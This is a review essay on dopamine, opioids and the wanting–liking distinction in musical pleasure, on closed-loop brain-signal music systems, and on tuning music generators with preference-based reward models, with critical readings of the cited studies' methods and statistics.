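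In people, the clearest evidence comes from Parkinson's disease, which depletes the brain's dopamine. Patients rate the taste of sugar and milkshakes as highly as anyone else, even when they have become apathetic about getting them. Some medicines for the disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45 per cent of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, sometimes to the point of compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. Other patients crave far more levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, than doctors prescribe. In brain scans of these patients, levodopa released more dopamine in those who wanted the drug more compulsively, but not in those who liked it more.

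People can also want something without noticing it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They told the researchers that both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. This study is the closest model for research on music, because it measured wanting and liking in the same people for long enough to see them diverge.

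### Unpredictable rewards

Rats are drawn more strongly to a cue that leads to food half the time than to one that leads to it every time. Robinson and Berridge also report that animals given uncertain food rewards later react more to amphetamine and take more of it. Uncertainty can therefore have effects that resemble sensitisation by a drug, even when the animal has previously received only food. Robinson and Berridge suggest that this may matter for gambling, and cite a study in which people with gambling problems released more dopamine in response to amphetamine than others did. That study can't show whether gambling had changed their brains or whether they already differed before they began gambling.

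In the rat experiments, the animal does not know whether the reward will arrive at all. Expectation models measure a different kind of uncertainty, in bits, such as a listener's uncertainty about which chord comes next in a song they are certain to enjoy. The rat's situation is closer to opening a video feed where perhaps one clip in five is any good.

### Objections to the theory

Rival theories attribute addiction to something other than excessive wanting. George Koob and colleagues hold that repeated use strengthens the brain's stress response until people take drugs mainly to relieve distress. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs for this reason, but note that some users relapse long after the distress has gone, or after happy events such as a promotion. Habit theorists argue that drug-taking becomes automatic, but automatic behaviour is poorly suited to the new problems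 users must solve every day to get money, find a dealer and avoid the police.

A more damaging objection to the evidence for sensitisation is that some rats that took cocaine for six or more hours a day showed neither greater physical activity nor greater dopamine release, its expected signs. Later experiments found both signs 30 days after the drug stopped, and Robinson and Berridge conclude that tolerance had hidden them. Rats that took cocaine in short binges with pauses between them, as people tend to, became more strongly sensitised than rats with continuous access. Researchers also disagree about whether addicted people's dopamine systems are overactive or underactive. Scans can support either view, because addicted people's dopamine response can look weak in a bare laboratory and strong when they prepare the drug with their own equipment.

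Philosophers and psychologists have objected to the word "compulsive" because addicted people can often resist for a while or respond to incentives. Robinson and Berridge reply that wanting can distort a choice without taking away the ability to choose. A person may resist an unusually strong urge many times, but a single failure can be enough for a relapse. This seems a fair description of compulsive use.

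The theory is harder to justify for behavioural addictions. Robinson and Berridge designed it for drugs, several of which act directly on the dopamine system. Their case for behavioural addictions rests largely on brain scans of people who already binge-eat, gamble compulsively or receive treatment for compulsive sex or pornography use. Cues for these activities trigger a stronger response in them than in people who do the same things recreationally. Robinson and Berridge infer that the activity itself sensitises these people, without a drug. But the stronger response could be a cause of the addiction, a consequence of it, or a sign of a vulnerability that underlies both. Their review also does not include music among the behavioural addictions it discusses.

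### Dopamine during music

Researchers can look for dopamine release with positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a weakly radioactive tracer that binds to dopamine receptors. Dopamine released by the brain occupies some of these receptors, so less tracer binds.

The best-known study of this kind, published in 2011, forms part of Valorie Salimpoor's doctoral thesis at McGill University, *Music, Emotion, and the Reward System* (Salimpoor, 2012). A PET scanner measured tracer binding while people listened to music they had chosen because it gave them chills, and to music that left them neutral. The chosen music released dopamine in the striatum, including the nucleus accumbens. PET is too slow to show when the dopamine was released, so the team also used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which follows blood flow from moment to moment. Among the areas that had released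 dopamine, those in the upper striatum were most active just before a chill, and the nucleus accumbens was most active during it.

Later writers often summarise this as one burst of dopamine in anticipation and another at the peak. *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder*, a literature review, places the first in the caudate and the second in the nucleus accumbens. However, the dopamine measurements covered whole scans, and the timing comes from the blood flow measurements.

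In Salimpoor's next study, published in 2013, people heard unfamiliar music in an fMRI scanner and could bid up to two dollars to own each piece. Activity in the nucleus accumbens during this first hearing predicted which pieces they would buy. So did the strength of its connection with the auditory cortex, though activity in the auditory cortex alone did not. A person who buys a song presumably expects to enjoy it again, so the bids combine wanting with a forecast of liking. The study also measured only small bids in one short session, so it did not test habitual listening.

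A newer PET study complicates the link between dopamine and pleasure. In *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans*, Fritz, Girbardt and colleagues (2026) scanned 15 people with a tracer for the D1 dopamine receptor. Salimpoor's tracer had measured the D2 receptor. They played an hour of instrumental music, both in its original form and spoiled by added copies a semitone higher and a tritone lower. Listeners rated the original 84 out of 100 for pleasantness and the spoiled version 31. Tracer binding in the striatum was 1.22 for both.

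Binding was about 3 per cent lower during music than during silence in the 13 people with complete scans, which suggests some dopamine release. But the team ran the silent scans at nine in the morning and the music scans at three in the afternoon, so the time of day could have caused the difference. Any other sound might also have produced it. Unlike Salimpoor, the team played everyone the same pieces, which may have affected listeners less intensely than a favourite song would. Even so, binding didn't distinguish music people liked from a version most of them disliked, which casts doubt on treating dopamine release as a measure of enjoyment.

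### Experiments that change dopamine

*Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues, 2019) used drugs to test whether dopamine causes musical pleasure or merely accompanies it, which scans cannot show. On three different days, 27 healthy people each took levodopa, which raises dopamine, risperidone, which blocks its receptors, and a lactose placebo, one per day. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which capsule was which.

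*Dopamine modulates reward experiences elicited by music*, from the University of Barcelona's Institute of Neuroscience, reports that the sessions were at least a week apart. Participants heard their own favourites and ten songs by performers such as Katy Perry, One Direction and Taylor Swift. They rated their pleasure during and after each song, and stated how much of their own money they would pay for it. The researchers also recorded their skin conductance.

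Levodopa increased both the bids and the pleasure ratings compared with the placebo, and risperidone reduced both. If dopamine affected only wanting, only the bids should have changed. Risperidone also made people less able to experience chills. Because risperidone has other effects, including on serotonin, the levodopa result is important evidence that dopamine is the cause, since levodopa acts in the opposite direction by a different route.

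Researchers in Robert Zatorre's lab in Montreal obtained a similar result in 2018 without a drug. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, which stimulates or inhibits brain circuits with magnetic pulses, according to McGill University's *Brain stimulation can change how much we enjoy and value music*. The team aimed the pulses at the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that influences the striatum, and compared the effects with those of a sham treatment. Exciting the area increased people's pleasure, their bodily arousal and the money they assigned to the music, while inhibiting it reduced all three. In a later experiment with 17 people in an fMRI scanner, pleasure and motivation followed the same pattern, and changes in the nucleus accumbens predicted both.

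The stimulation did not target dopamine alone. Dopamine is a plausible intermediary, because a PET study cited by Fritz and colleagues found that magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex released dopamine in the caudate. But strengthening a whole circuit could affect wanting and liking together for many reasons, so the stimulation experiment is weaker evidence about dopamine than Ferreri's.

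### Opioids and musical pleasure

If liking depends on opioids, blocking them should make music less enjoyable. In *Anhedonia to music and mu-opioids*, Mallik, Chanda and Levitin (2017) gave people 50 milligrams of naltrexone, an opioid blocker, and a placebo, a week apart. Each person heard two recordings of their own choice that gave them intense pleasure, and two neutral pieces. Of the 21 participants, four withdrew after bad reactions to naltrexone and two were excluded because of equipment failures, leaving 15.

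Pleasure in the favourite music fell from 6.3 to 5.8 on a ten-point scale under naltrexone, and the change for neutral music was not significant. Mallik and colleagues also recorded the facial muscles people use to smile and frown, and naltrexone reduced activity in both sets during the favourite music. They interpret this as a weakening of both positive and negative emotion. The evidence is fragile. The t-test for the pleasure ratings reaches the usual significance threshold only if it is one-sided, although a second test gave a much smaller p-value. For neutral music, Mallik and colleagues write that smile-muscle activity fell under naltrexone, but their printed averages show a rise.

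Later experiments have not confirmed the change in pleasure. Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2023), in *The role of opioid transmission in music‐induced pleasure*, gave 21 people naltrexone and, on another occasion, oxycodone, which activates opioid receptors. Neither drug changed how much pleasure people reported or whether they had chills. But moments of pleasure produced a larger skin-conductance response after oxycodone than after naltrexone, and the drugs had a similar effect during a task with money prizes. Putkinen and colleagues count this as one of two experiments that failed to replicate the effect on reported pleasure, though both found some effect on bodily arousal.

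Putkinen's PET study measured opioid receptors directly. Fifteen women made playlists of music that gave them strong pleasure, mostly pop, R&B and hip-hop. They lay in a scanner for 51 minutes with the music and, on another day, without it. They reported an average of six chills each. Tracer binding was higher with music in the ventral striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and several other areas, which was surprising because more binding usually means the brain has released less of its own opioids. Putkinen and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show whether opioid activity went up or down.

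They place more weight on the finding that women who had more chills had lower binding in the right nucleus accumbens (a correlation of −0.52), which they take as a sign of opioid release during intense pleasure. But this correlation uses binding during the music, not the change from silence, so women with fewer available receptors to begin with could simply be more prone to chills. The number of chills is also a rough measure of enjoyment. In the first study in her thesis, Salimpoor found that a listener's overall pleasure in a piece correlated at 0.74 with the intensity of the chills but only 0.29 with their number.

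Opioids may also affect musical wanting, which would further blur the theory's division between wanting and liking. In the preprint *Opioids modulate Curiosity-Driven Exploration in Music*, naltrexone didn't change people's curiosity ratings, but it made them explore less music when they were highly curious and stood to lose money.

### Why dopamine might change musical pleasure

Rats without dopamine still enjoy sugar, yet people with slightly more dopamine enjoy songs more. The difference in measures, lip-licking for rats and slider ratings for people, can't fully explain this, because the Parkinson's patients also gave ratings and rated milkshakes normally despite their loss of dopamine.

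In the UB Institute of Neuroscience's account, Laura Ferreri suggests that dopamine plays a different part in abstract rewards than in food. Babies like sugar without having to learn to, whereas enjoying a delayed chord depends on having learned what usually follows. The suggestion is reasonable because dopamine is important for learning, but so far it does little more than restate the result. It would be more convincing if the same drugs changed the pleasure people take in paintings or poems.

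Putkinen and colleagues think that dopamine and opioids probably work together. They cite evidence that opioid release in the midbrain can alter dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, and Mallik and colleagues cite rat experiments in which blocking opioid receptors lowered dopamine. This influence of opioids on dopamine could explain why an opioid blocker reduces wanting, but explaining levodopa's effect on pleasure would require dopamine to influence opioids, or to affect pleasure by a route that bypasses them. A further problem is that in Mas-Herrero's experiment, drugs acting on the supposed liking system did not change reported liking.

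A third explanation seems more promising. With food, the wanting comes mostly before the first bite, but a song makes people want the next part while they are enjoying the current one. Mallik and colleagues make this point about their own experiment. For example, in Salimpoor's data on chills, pleasure ratings rose above the average for the piece about six seconds before a chill, rose again three seconds before it and peaked with the chill. A listener who moves the slider up during those six seconds is reporting the pleasure of anticipation. If levodopa intensifies this wanting and people count it as part of their enjoyment, their ratings will rise even if the chill feels no better.

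Mallik and colleagues propose using computer-generated music that contains only the anticipation to separate wanting from liking. A generator could produce a long build-up that never reaches its chorus, and researchers could test whether levodopa changes ratings of the build-up more than ratings of a chorus that comes without warning. If levodopa changed both ratings equally, dopamine would probably be affecting liking too.

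Someone who enjoys a song more will sensibly pay more for it, so a higher bid may be a result of greater pleasure. By "wanting", Robinson and Berridge mean a pull that cues can trigger and that people may not be aware of, and a considered offer of money is a poor measure of it. The music experiments have therefore shown that dopamine affects enjoyment and willingness to pay together, but they have not measured the kind of wanting that grows in addiction well enough to show whether it can separate from musical pleasure.

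### What a generator would be maximising

Replays and purchases do not show why someone sought out the music. The cocaine users favoured a button they considered worthless, so behaviour can differ greatly from reported experience. A personal generator trained to maximise replays could therefore increase wanting without increasing pleasure.

Over a single session, the gap between wanting and liking is probably a small problem. In the drug and stimulation experiments, the amount people would pay rose and fell with the pleasure they reported, so a bid or an early replay is a reasonable clue to enjoyment. Sensitisation would take repeated exposure, but the people in Ferreri's experiment had only three sessions. None of these experiments shows sensitisation to music, and none was designed to look for it. Some listeners say in surveys that they crave music, but a single report of craving cannot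 show that wanting has grown while liking has not.

Researchers would need to follow the same listeners over months of use to detect sensitisation. They could measure wanting by how hard a person will work to keep listening after hearing a familiar opening, and liking by the person's ratings while the music plays. The theory predicts that in some vulnerable people effort would rise without any rise in ratings. A comparison group using an ordinary catalogue would show whether generated music made any difference.

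The brain scans cannot replace that experiment. Mallik and colleagues conclude that music uses the same reward pathways as food, drugs and sex. This would be expected of anything people enjoy and seek out, so it is little evidence that music is addictive, though people sometimes take it that way. Drugs such as cocaine act on the dopamine system chemically, at doses the user can keep raising, while music has to work through the ears and the listener's expectations. It is unknown whether a very good optimiser could narrow that gap.

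Measuring the body instead of behaviour would not solve the problem either. Dopamine at the D1 receptor was the same for music people liked and for a dissonant version of it. In Mas-Herrero's experiment, skin conductance differed between the drugs but reported pleasure did not, so a system that maximised skin conductance could increase a listener's physical arousal without making the music more enjoyable. Pleasure ratings given during the music seem safer, although they may include some anticipation.

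The work on unpredictable rewards suggests a further disadvantage of maximising engagement rather than pleasure. Dull songs would not help a system that maximises the pleasure of each song. But one that maximises return visits might find by trial and error, without any designer intending it, that mixing excellent songs with mediocre ones keeps a person searching, as half-reliable cues do with rats. These experiments did not test whether people respond to songs this way, but a service could check its own system by looking for listeners who return more often as their average rating falls.

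## Experiments that steer music by the listener's own response

Unlike the drug and scanner experiments, a smaller group of experiments changes the music according to the listener's response. These come closest to testing music made to please one person, although many of them select or distort existing recordings rather than generate new music.

### The Chill Brain-Music Interface

Sotaro Kondoh and colleagues at Keio University in Japan built the best-documented system of this kind, described in *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists*. The 24 participants first heard 90 seconds of each of six songs, three they had chosen for giving them chills and three chosen by another participant. With their own songs, they averaged 20.7 chills and a pleasure rating of 86 out of 100, compared with 6.7 chills and a rating of 57 with the other participant's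 songs. The team dropped two people who did not show this pattern clearly.

The team then trained two models for each person. The acoustic model was trained on only six songs to predict the person's ratings from features of the sound. The brain model was trained to distinguish the person's own songs from the other songs using signals from electrodes in the earphones. The system treats the brain model's output as an estimate of pleasure.

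The acoustic model ranked 7,225 songs from the Japanese weekly charts of 2018 to 2022, and the system used the ranking to build four playlists of seven songs. Two were meant to please and drew on the top of the ranking, while the two meant to displease drew on the bottom. All four opened with a song from the middle of the ranking as a baseline. In one playlist of each kind, the brain model scored every song as it played, and the system retrained the acoustic model on that score and re-ranked the candidates before choosing the next song. The other two kept the original ranking.

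Twenty people's results went into the final analysis. The chills are those that people reported during the six songs after the baseline:

| Playlist | Mean chills | Mean pleasure rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing, updated by brain signals | 10.5 | 69 |
| Pleasing, acoustic features only | 9.5 | 60 |
| Displeasing, acoustic features only | 6.3 | 51 |
| Displeasing, updated by brain signals | 4.9 | 49 |

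The pleasing playlist with brain updates clearly produced more chills and pleasure than the displeasing one with brain updates, but this shows only that the system could tell good choices from deliberately bad ones. The brain signals' contribution has to be judged by comparing the two pleasing playlists, where neither the extra chill (p = 0.242) nor the extra nine points of pleasure (p = 0.443) was statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in pleasure runs from 4 points worse to 22 points better, so the experiment was too small to rule out a large benefit.

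In a news release, *Chill Brain-Music Interface* (2026), Keio University described the results much more confidently, saying that the superiority of the brain-updated playlist had been "conclusively demonstrated" and that the system "outperformed" methods using acoustics alone. Kondoh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in the paper because the brain-updated playlist differed significantly from the displeasing ones on many measures, while the acoustic playlist did so on only two. This is a common statistical mistake. One playlist can differ significantly from a third while another falls just short, even if there is no reliable difference between those two. Kondoh and colleagues all declare that they work for VIE, the company that makes the earphones.

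The university also presented the acoustic playlist as a stand-in for a commercial streaming service. This overstates the similarity, because a streaming service can draw on years of one person's listening and on the habits of millions of others. A model trained on six songs might improve with almost any further information, including a quick rating after each song. A fifth playlist that used those ratings would have shown whether the brain recordings helped more than ratings did.

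### Pleasure or familiarity

In data from 17 people, the brain-updated playlist scored higher than the acoustic one on the brain model's own measure. But the system had been choosing songs to raise that score, so the score would have gone up whether or not it measured pleasure. The score was also no higher for the pleasing acoustic playlist than for either of the displeasing ones, although listeners rated the pleasing playlist about ten points higher.

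This may be explained by how the team trained the brain model to tell "own song" from "someone else's song", since it could use any difference between the two. People know their own songs well, can anticipate the changes and may remember where they first heard them. Participants also pressed the chill key three times as often during their own songs. The team removed muscle noise from the recordings, but some trace of the movement of pressing the key could have remained.

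The model labelled 74 per cent of its test data correctly. The team cut the recordings into four-second windows, each overlapping the next by two seconds, and assigned the windows at random to training or testing. Most test windows therefore shared part of their data with a training window, and all of them came from the same six songs as the training windows. The result shows that the model could recognise further moments of recordings it had already learned from, but not that it could detect pleasure in a new song.

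A better design would train the model on equally familiar songs, some that the person loves and some that they are sick of, and test it on whole songs left out of its training. A system that detected familiarity instead of pleasure would be less accurate, and it would also keep steering people towards music they already know.

For now, listeners who want chills would do better with music they already love. Even the best playlist produced only about half as many chills as people had reported with their own favourites, though the team had chosen the passages of those favourites where people expected chills.

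### Teaching listeners to raise a reward signal

In neurofeedback, a person sees or hears a live measure of their own brain activity and learns to change it. The 2026 preprint *Music-to My Brain* reports three double-blind studies, with 80 people in total, that used music each person already enjoyed as the feedback. The researchers tracked a pattern in scalp recordings that they had matched to scanner measurements of the ventral striatum. As listeners raised this marker, the music became more rewarding.

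MedPath's *Reward Circuit Modulation Via fMRI-informed-EEG-based Musical Neurofeedback*, a registration for what appears to be the same research programme in Tel Aviv, describes a system that distorts a song the listener has chosen and removes the distortion as the marker rises. The effect could reinforce itself, because clearer music is more enjoyable, and the enjoyment may raise the marker and clear the music further.

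The researchers therefore needed a comparison group that heard equally good music without controlling it. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's record of the same trial, each person in the sham group heard changes driven by another participant's brain activity. For half of them, the changes ran in reverse, in case the order mattered. This design is much stronger than Keio's because only the link between brain and music differs between the groups.

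People who received real feedback learned to raise the marker. In the two studies with repeated training, they could still raise it when the feedback stopped. While they listened to the trained music, the connection between their right auditory cortex and ventral striatum also strengthened more than it did in the sham group.

The effect on their enjoyment is less clear. People who were better at raising the marker also reported a greater general capacity for pleasure, but perhaps people who enjoy things easily find the training easier. If all three studies used the registered method, the most rewarding version of a song was the undistorted recording. The loop played music people already loved, whereas a personal generator would have to make something they liked at least as much.

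### Programs that compose from brain signals

In *A closed-loop, music-based brain-computer interface for emotion mediation*, Ehrlich, Agres and colleagues (2019) built a program that continuously composes music for piano, cello and bass. It repeats a simple chord progression and varies the mode, tempo, density of notes, pitch and loudness. A headset records the listener's brain activity, and a classifier converts it into a score from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy). The program adjusts the music to that score twice a second, so a listener who seems happier hears faster and brighter music.

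Eleven people, not wearing the headset, first rated how excited and how positive excerpts made them feel. Their excitement ratings matched the program's settings fairly well (a median correlation of 0.74), and their positivity ratings matched less well (0.52). Five men then tried to push the music towards happy or sad, mostly by recalling memories or thinking of things they were looking forward to. Three of them succeeded in at least one direction, by a lenient statistical standard. The classifier correctly distinguished happy from sad only 58 per cent of the time in the first session and 65 per cent in the second. Ehrlich and colleagues acknowledge that tense face or neck muscles may have affected the signal.

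Plenty of people love sad songs, so a scale from sad to happy doesn't measure pleasure. Ehrlich's program also mirrors the listener's mood without trying to improve it. Other researchers have given their systems a goal. *Music in the loop*, by Sayal, Direito and colleagues (2025), describes such systems in a review of 15 experiments that combined music with neurofeedback. A composing program by Daly and colleagues estimates a listener's state from brain, heart and breathing signals, then picks music to move them towards a target such as calm. It worked for most participants. In another experiment, live pianists made their playing more or less pleasant according to activity in the listener's amygdala.

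Most of these loops require listeners to try to control something, which a consumer product probably wouldn't. But a loop can apparently affect someone who doesn't know it exists. In one experiment in the review, which came closer to everyday listening, people sat with their eyes closed and heard classical music, unaware that one of their own brain rhythms was controlling its volume. That rhythm grew significantly stronger after the session with feedback, but not after a session without it.

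### Generators tuned by brain signals or ratings

These composing programs follow rules that their designers wrote. Neupane, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Brainwave Entrainment via Generative Audio Models*, instead tuned MusicGen, a text-to-music model. They recorded 49 people listening to 43 tracks with a single-sensor headband and measured alpha waves, a brain rhythm that accompanies relaxed wakefulness. They then trained a reward model to predict which tracks raised alpha, and trained MusicGen to increase the predicted score.

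The predicted score rose from −3 to 9, but listeners' alpha activity did not differ significantly between music from the tuned generator and music from the original one (p = 0.381). Alpha fell below its resting level with both, though less with the tuned one.

This could be over-optimisation, since the training objective published by Neupane and colleagues has no drift penalty to limit it. But the reward model may have been poor from the start. Its validation loss ended at 0.56, while a model that gave even odds on every pair would score 0.69. Each seven-second clip was given the score of its whole session, so the model had few distinct scores to learn from. The validation sample was also small and could have missed a modest effect. Because the experiment pooled everyone's responses, it tested whether a brain signal can steer a generator at all, not the harder problem of matching individual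 taste.

Ratings have worked better, in the opinion of the listeners who gave them. *Prompt-Optimized Music Generation* (Ohya, Ayedoun and Tokumaru, 2026) describes a system tested on 15 students. Each student enters four words describing the music they want, and the software adds four more. MusicGen turns variations on these words into ten ten-second clips, which the student rates from 1 to 10. The software then favours words from highly rated clips and drops words from those with very low ratings. A word that keeps doing well becomes permanent, and the search ends when nearly all the words are permanent.

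Fourteen of the 15 students agreed that the music came to suit them better, though ten of them agreed only slightly. Nothing else in the experiment confirms the improvement. The students rated the clips in each batch relative to one another, so their average ratings stayed flat by design, and nobody did a blind comparison of the first and last clips. The search would also have settled on some set of words whether or not that set was the best.

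Eight of the 15 students said the direction they wanted had changed as they went. Ohya and colleagues see this as discovery, and it may well be, because people often don't know what they would like until they hear it. Students would also be expected to report this if they had gradually adapted to what MusicGen does well. Either way, they reported a shift in their preferences within a single experiment, using a system that nobody designed to cause one.

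Rating the clips took a lot of effort. The designers expected each round to take three to five minutes, so a student who went through 13 rounds would have spent about 40 to 65 minutes and given 130 ratings to get one ten-second clip. Students who went through more rounds reported more fatigue (a correlation of 0.77). Designers of similar systems would want to remove this effort by using skips or bodily signals instead of ratings, but the effort also gives people a reason to stop.

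### Loss of pleasure, low mood and dementia

Slightly better playlists would be a small benefit for most people, but they could matter far more to someone with anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure in things a person used to enjoy. Anhedonia is common in major depression, and Amital, Gross and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward System EEG–fMRI-Pattern Neurofeedback for Major Depressive Disorder with Anhedonia* that standard antidepressants often fail to relieve it.

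Researchers have tested a commercial device called Prism, which uses the same kind of ventral striatum marker as the Tel Aviv music studies but gives feedback through an animated scene. A dog tries to get its owner's attention, and if the patient raises the marker, the owner takes the dog for a walk. The designers made separate stages for anticipating and enjoying the reward, to match wanting and liking. The device adapts the course of the story but uses the same pictures for every patient, rather than generating images to suit each one's taste.

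Thirty-four of the 44 enrolled patients completed ten sessions. Their depression scores fell by 8 points from an average of about 19, and 11 went into remission. Their anhedonia scores fell by 6.3 points from about 39. The results are encouraging, but the study had no control group and two-thirds of the patients were taking antidepressants, so some or all of the improvement could have come from expectation, attention or the passage of time. The paper also reports that three-quarters of patients at least halved their anhedonia scores, which is hard to reconcile with an average fall of 16 per cent. Several authors are affiliated with GrayMatters Health, which makes Prism.

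Controlled trials should provide stronger evidence. *PRISM Neurofeedback Training for MDD Anhedonic Patients*, which included a sham treatment, ended in September 2025 with only 19 participants. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists a double-blind trial planned for 170 participants, and the record on Syfrah (2025) gives May 2027 as the expected completion date for its main measurements.

Music has better support as a treatment than closed loops do. *Music Therapy for Reduction of Anhedonia* cites a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of medical trials, which found that music therapy reduced depression and anxiety and improved daily functioning. A closed loop might add to these benefits if it had a good signal to follow. Drug Discovery News describes a candidate from a study of 23 people whose depression other treatments had not relieved. When brainwaves in three regions were more closely synchronised,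 these patients enjoyed music more and had milder symptoms. Nobody yet knows whether music chosen to increase the synchrony would help them.

The older experiments in Sayal and colleagues' review are suggestive but weak. In one, older people with depression used their brain signals to make music louder and faster, and their depression scores improved. In another, two of three patients left unresponsive by severe brain injury changed a brain rhythm when doing so played their favourite songs. Only six of the 15 experiments had any control group or condition, and none tested whether music worked better than another form of feedback.

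None of the 15 experiments concerned dementia, although dementia care seems a natural use. Someone who can no longer name a song may still respond to it, and a system that measured the response could find music that carers would never think of. But a person with advanced dementia may be unable to say that they have had enough, so somebody else would have to watch for distress and decide when to stop the music.

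### Craving, control and regret

None of these teams appears to have asked whether people craved the music afterwards, found it hard to stop or later regretted the time they spent listening. Kondoh's participants answered 14 questions after each playlist, including some about stress and life purpose, but all four playlists together lasted only about 40 minutes. Prism's patients had ten sessions over several weeks, and their doctors recorded side effects. But clinicians set the timetable, so patients had no chance to overuse it.

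The Tel Aviv registration comes closest to measuring wanting. MedPath lists a task in which people choose between easy and hard work, with varying sums of money on offer and varying chances of being paid. The researchers predicted that after training, people would more often choose the hard work for a large but unlikely payment. The task measures general motivation, not the pull of the music, but it could detect a side effect of the training. Greater willingness to pursue an unlikely reward might be a sign of recovery in a patient with anhedonia, but it would be worrying in someone prone to gambling.

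Vulnerable listeners seldom take part in these experiments. The Tel Aviv study excluded anyone with a psychiatric diagnosis, and Amital's team excluded people with a recent substance use disorder unless it was mild. Both precautions are sensible, but they remove some of the people most likely to be vulnerable. The samples are also small. If a system led one listener in 50 into compulsive use, a random group of 20 would have only a one-in-three chance of including such a person. A single session would also be too short to reveal the habit.

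Some of this would be easy to fix. Researchers could leave the music on when a session officially ends, record how long each person stays, and ask them a week later whether they were glad they stayed.

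## Computer studies of what happens when predicted enjoyment is maximised

Listeners in an experiment tire after a few dozen songs, but software can generate and score thousands of pieces overnight. This lets researchers maximise a predicted enjoyment score and examine the resulting music. Most of these studies use predictions of average taste and check the results with other automatic measures, a short listening test or a simulated listener.

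### Training a generator on preferences

MusicRL was the first music generator that researchers tuned on human feedback. Cideron and colleagues began with MusicLM, a Google model that builds audio from a long series of numerical codes, drawing each one from probabilities that depend on the codes before it. They tuned it by reinforcement learning. MusicLM made a clip from a text caption, and a reward model scored it. If the score was higher than the training program had predicted, the program made each choice of code that had produced the clip slightly more probable, and if it was lower, slightly less. A penalty for drifting from the original model kept the generator close to it.

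The team tuned one version on users' choices between clips, a second on automatic scores for sound quality and match with the caption, and a third on the automatic scores and then the users' choices. Experienced listeners compared clips made from 101 prompts. Ignoring ties, they preferred the version tuned on users' choices to the original 74 per cent of the time, the version tuned on automatic scores 83 per cent of the time, and the version tuned on both 87 per cent of the time.

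A reward model that picked the preferred clip only 60 per cent of the time still improved the music, presumably because its errors on single pairs partly cancel out over thousands of clips. Some of the gain was probably in recording quality. The automatic quality score rose from 3.5 to 4 out of 5 in the version tuned only on users' choices, although nothing in its training targeted quality.

The improvement soon stopped. Tuning on users' choices led to over-optimisation in under 2,000 steps, while the automatic scores took around 10,000 steps to optimise. Cideron and colleagues chose which version to keep partly by listening to the music. A service that retuned a generator for each of a million listeners would have nobody to check every version this way.

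Developers can also train the generator directly on recorded choices between pairs of pieces, without a separate reward model. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rearranges the formula for the best generator under a drift penalty to express the reward in terms of the generator, as β · log(p/p₀) plus a constant. DPO then puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the generator to fit the recorded choices.

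Suppose the tuned generator makes the preferred piece twice as often as the reference did, and the rejected piece half as often. This implies an 80 per cent chance that the listener prefers the first piece at β = 1, but only 53 per cent at β = 0.1, so training has to move the generator much further at the lower β to fit the same choices.

### How well models predict average taste

Reward models for music have improved since MusicRL. For *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) collected 4,027 pairs of clips from 23 generators and had 31 annotators choose the more musical clip in each. On 500 pairs held out of training, their best model matched the annotator's choice 78 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google.

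When three people judged those 500 pairs again, they matched the original choices 75 per cent of the time. Most of the remaining disagreement is between people, so a model of average taste has little room to improve on this test. The same model scored 73 per cent on choices from Music Arena, a public site where visitors compare generated clips. That score slightly overstates its accuracy, because Ma and colleagues had removed the pairs that visitors called a tie or rejected outright.

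*TuneJury* describes a smaller model, trained on about 17,500 pairs, that chose correctly in 71 per cent of held-out cases. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the two scores were furthest apart, but only 46 per cent of the time, no better than chance, when they were closest. A model like this can reliably reject a bad piece, but it is little help in choosing between several good ones, which a generator must do once its output is decent.

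The model also became outdated quickly. Its accuracy fell to about 54 per cent on Music Arena pairs from February and March 2026, after its training data ended, and was 64 per cent on pairs from April. Some of the drop came from inconsistent human choices and some from generators absent from the training data. A correction for each new generator, fitted to about 100 pairs, recovered around five percentage points.

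### How well models predict one person's taste

The evidence for individual listeners is thinner, and the figures are lower. For chatbots, a useful comparison, *P-GenRM* (2026) reports 65 per cent accuracy at predicting which of two answers a particular user preferred, against 56 to 63 per cent for the alternatives it tested.

In *Inferring Value Criteria from Ordinal Preferences*, Hidaka, Imasato and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could learn a taste in music from rankings alone. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote three short pieces, and a simulated rater ranked them against the best piece so far. Each rater was a formula with a hidden target, such as a tempo of 150 beats per minute or a melody that always rises. Over 480 runs, the system closed 52 per cent of the gap between the starting piece and a perfect score, while the best of 60 varied pieces written without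 feedback closed 62 per cent.

Feedback helped with only two of the 16 raters. The system did little better than chance at predicting how a rater would rank unfamiliar music. This result is discouraging because the raters' tastes were far simpler than any person's. However, the open language model was well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, and Hidaka and colleagues had it write scores in letter notation, a skill that a dedicated music generator doesn't need.

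A written profile of the listener has worked better. In Mao, Wang and colleagues' *PAG-Agent* (2026), a language model is given eight of a person's favourite songs and their age, occupation, cultural background and personality type. It summarises the person's taste, including styles to avoid, and a second model turns the summary into instructions for a music generator such as Suno. Fifty people rated the resulting albums 4.76 out of 5 for personal preference. Albums made from the same information without the written profile scored 4.12, and albums made from a generic prompt scored 3.68.

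Listeners rated musicality separately from their own taste, and those ratings hardly differed between the three, so the gain seems to come from a better fit to each listener's taste. Nobody told the listeners that the albums were personal, which removes one source of bias. But Mao and colleagues published the averages without margins of error, and no listener rated an album made for somebody else, which would have been the most direct test of personalisation. The system also personalises music without maximising anything, because it makes each album in one attempt and does not use the listener's response.

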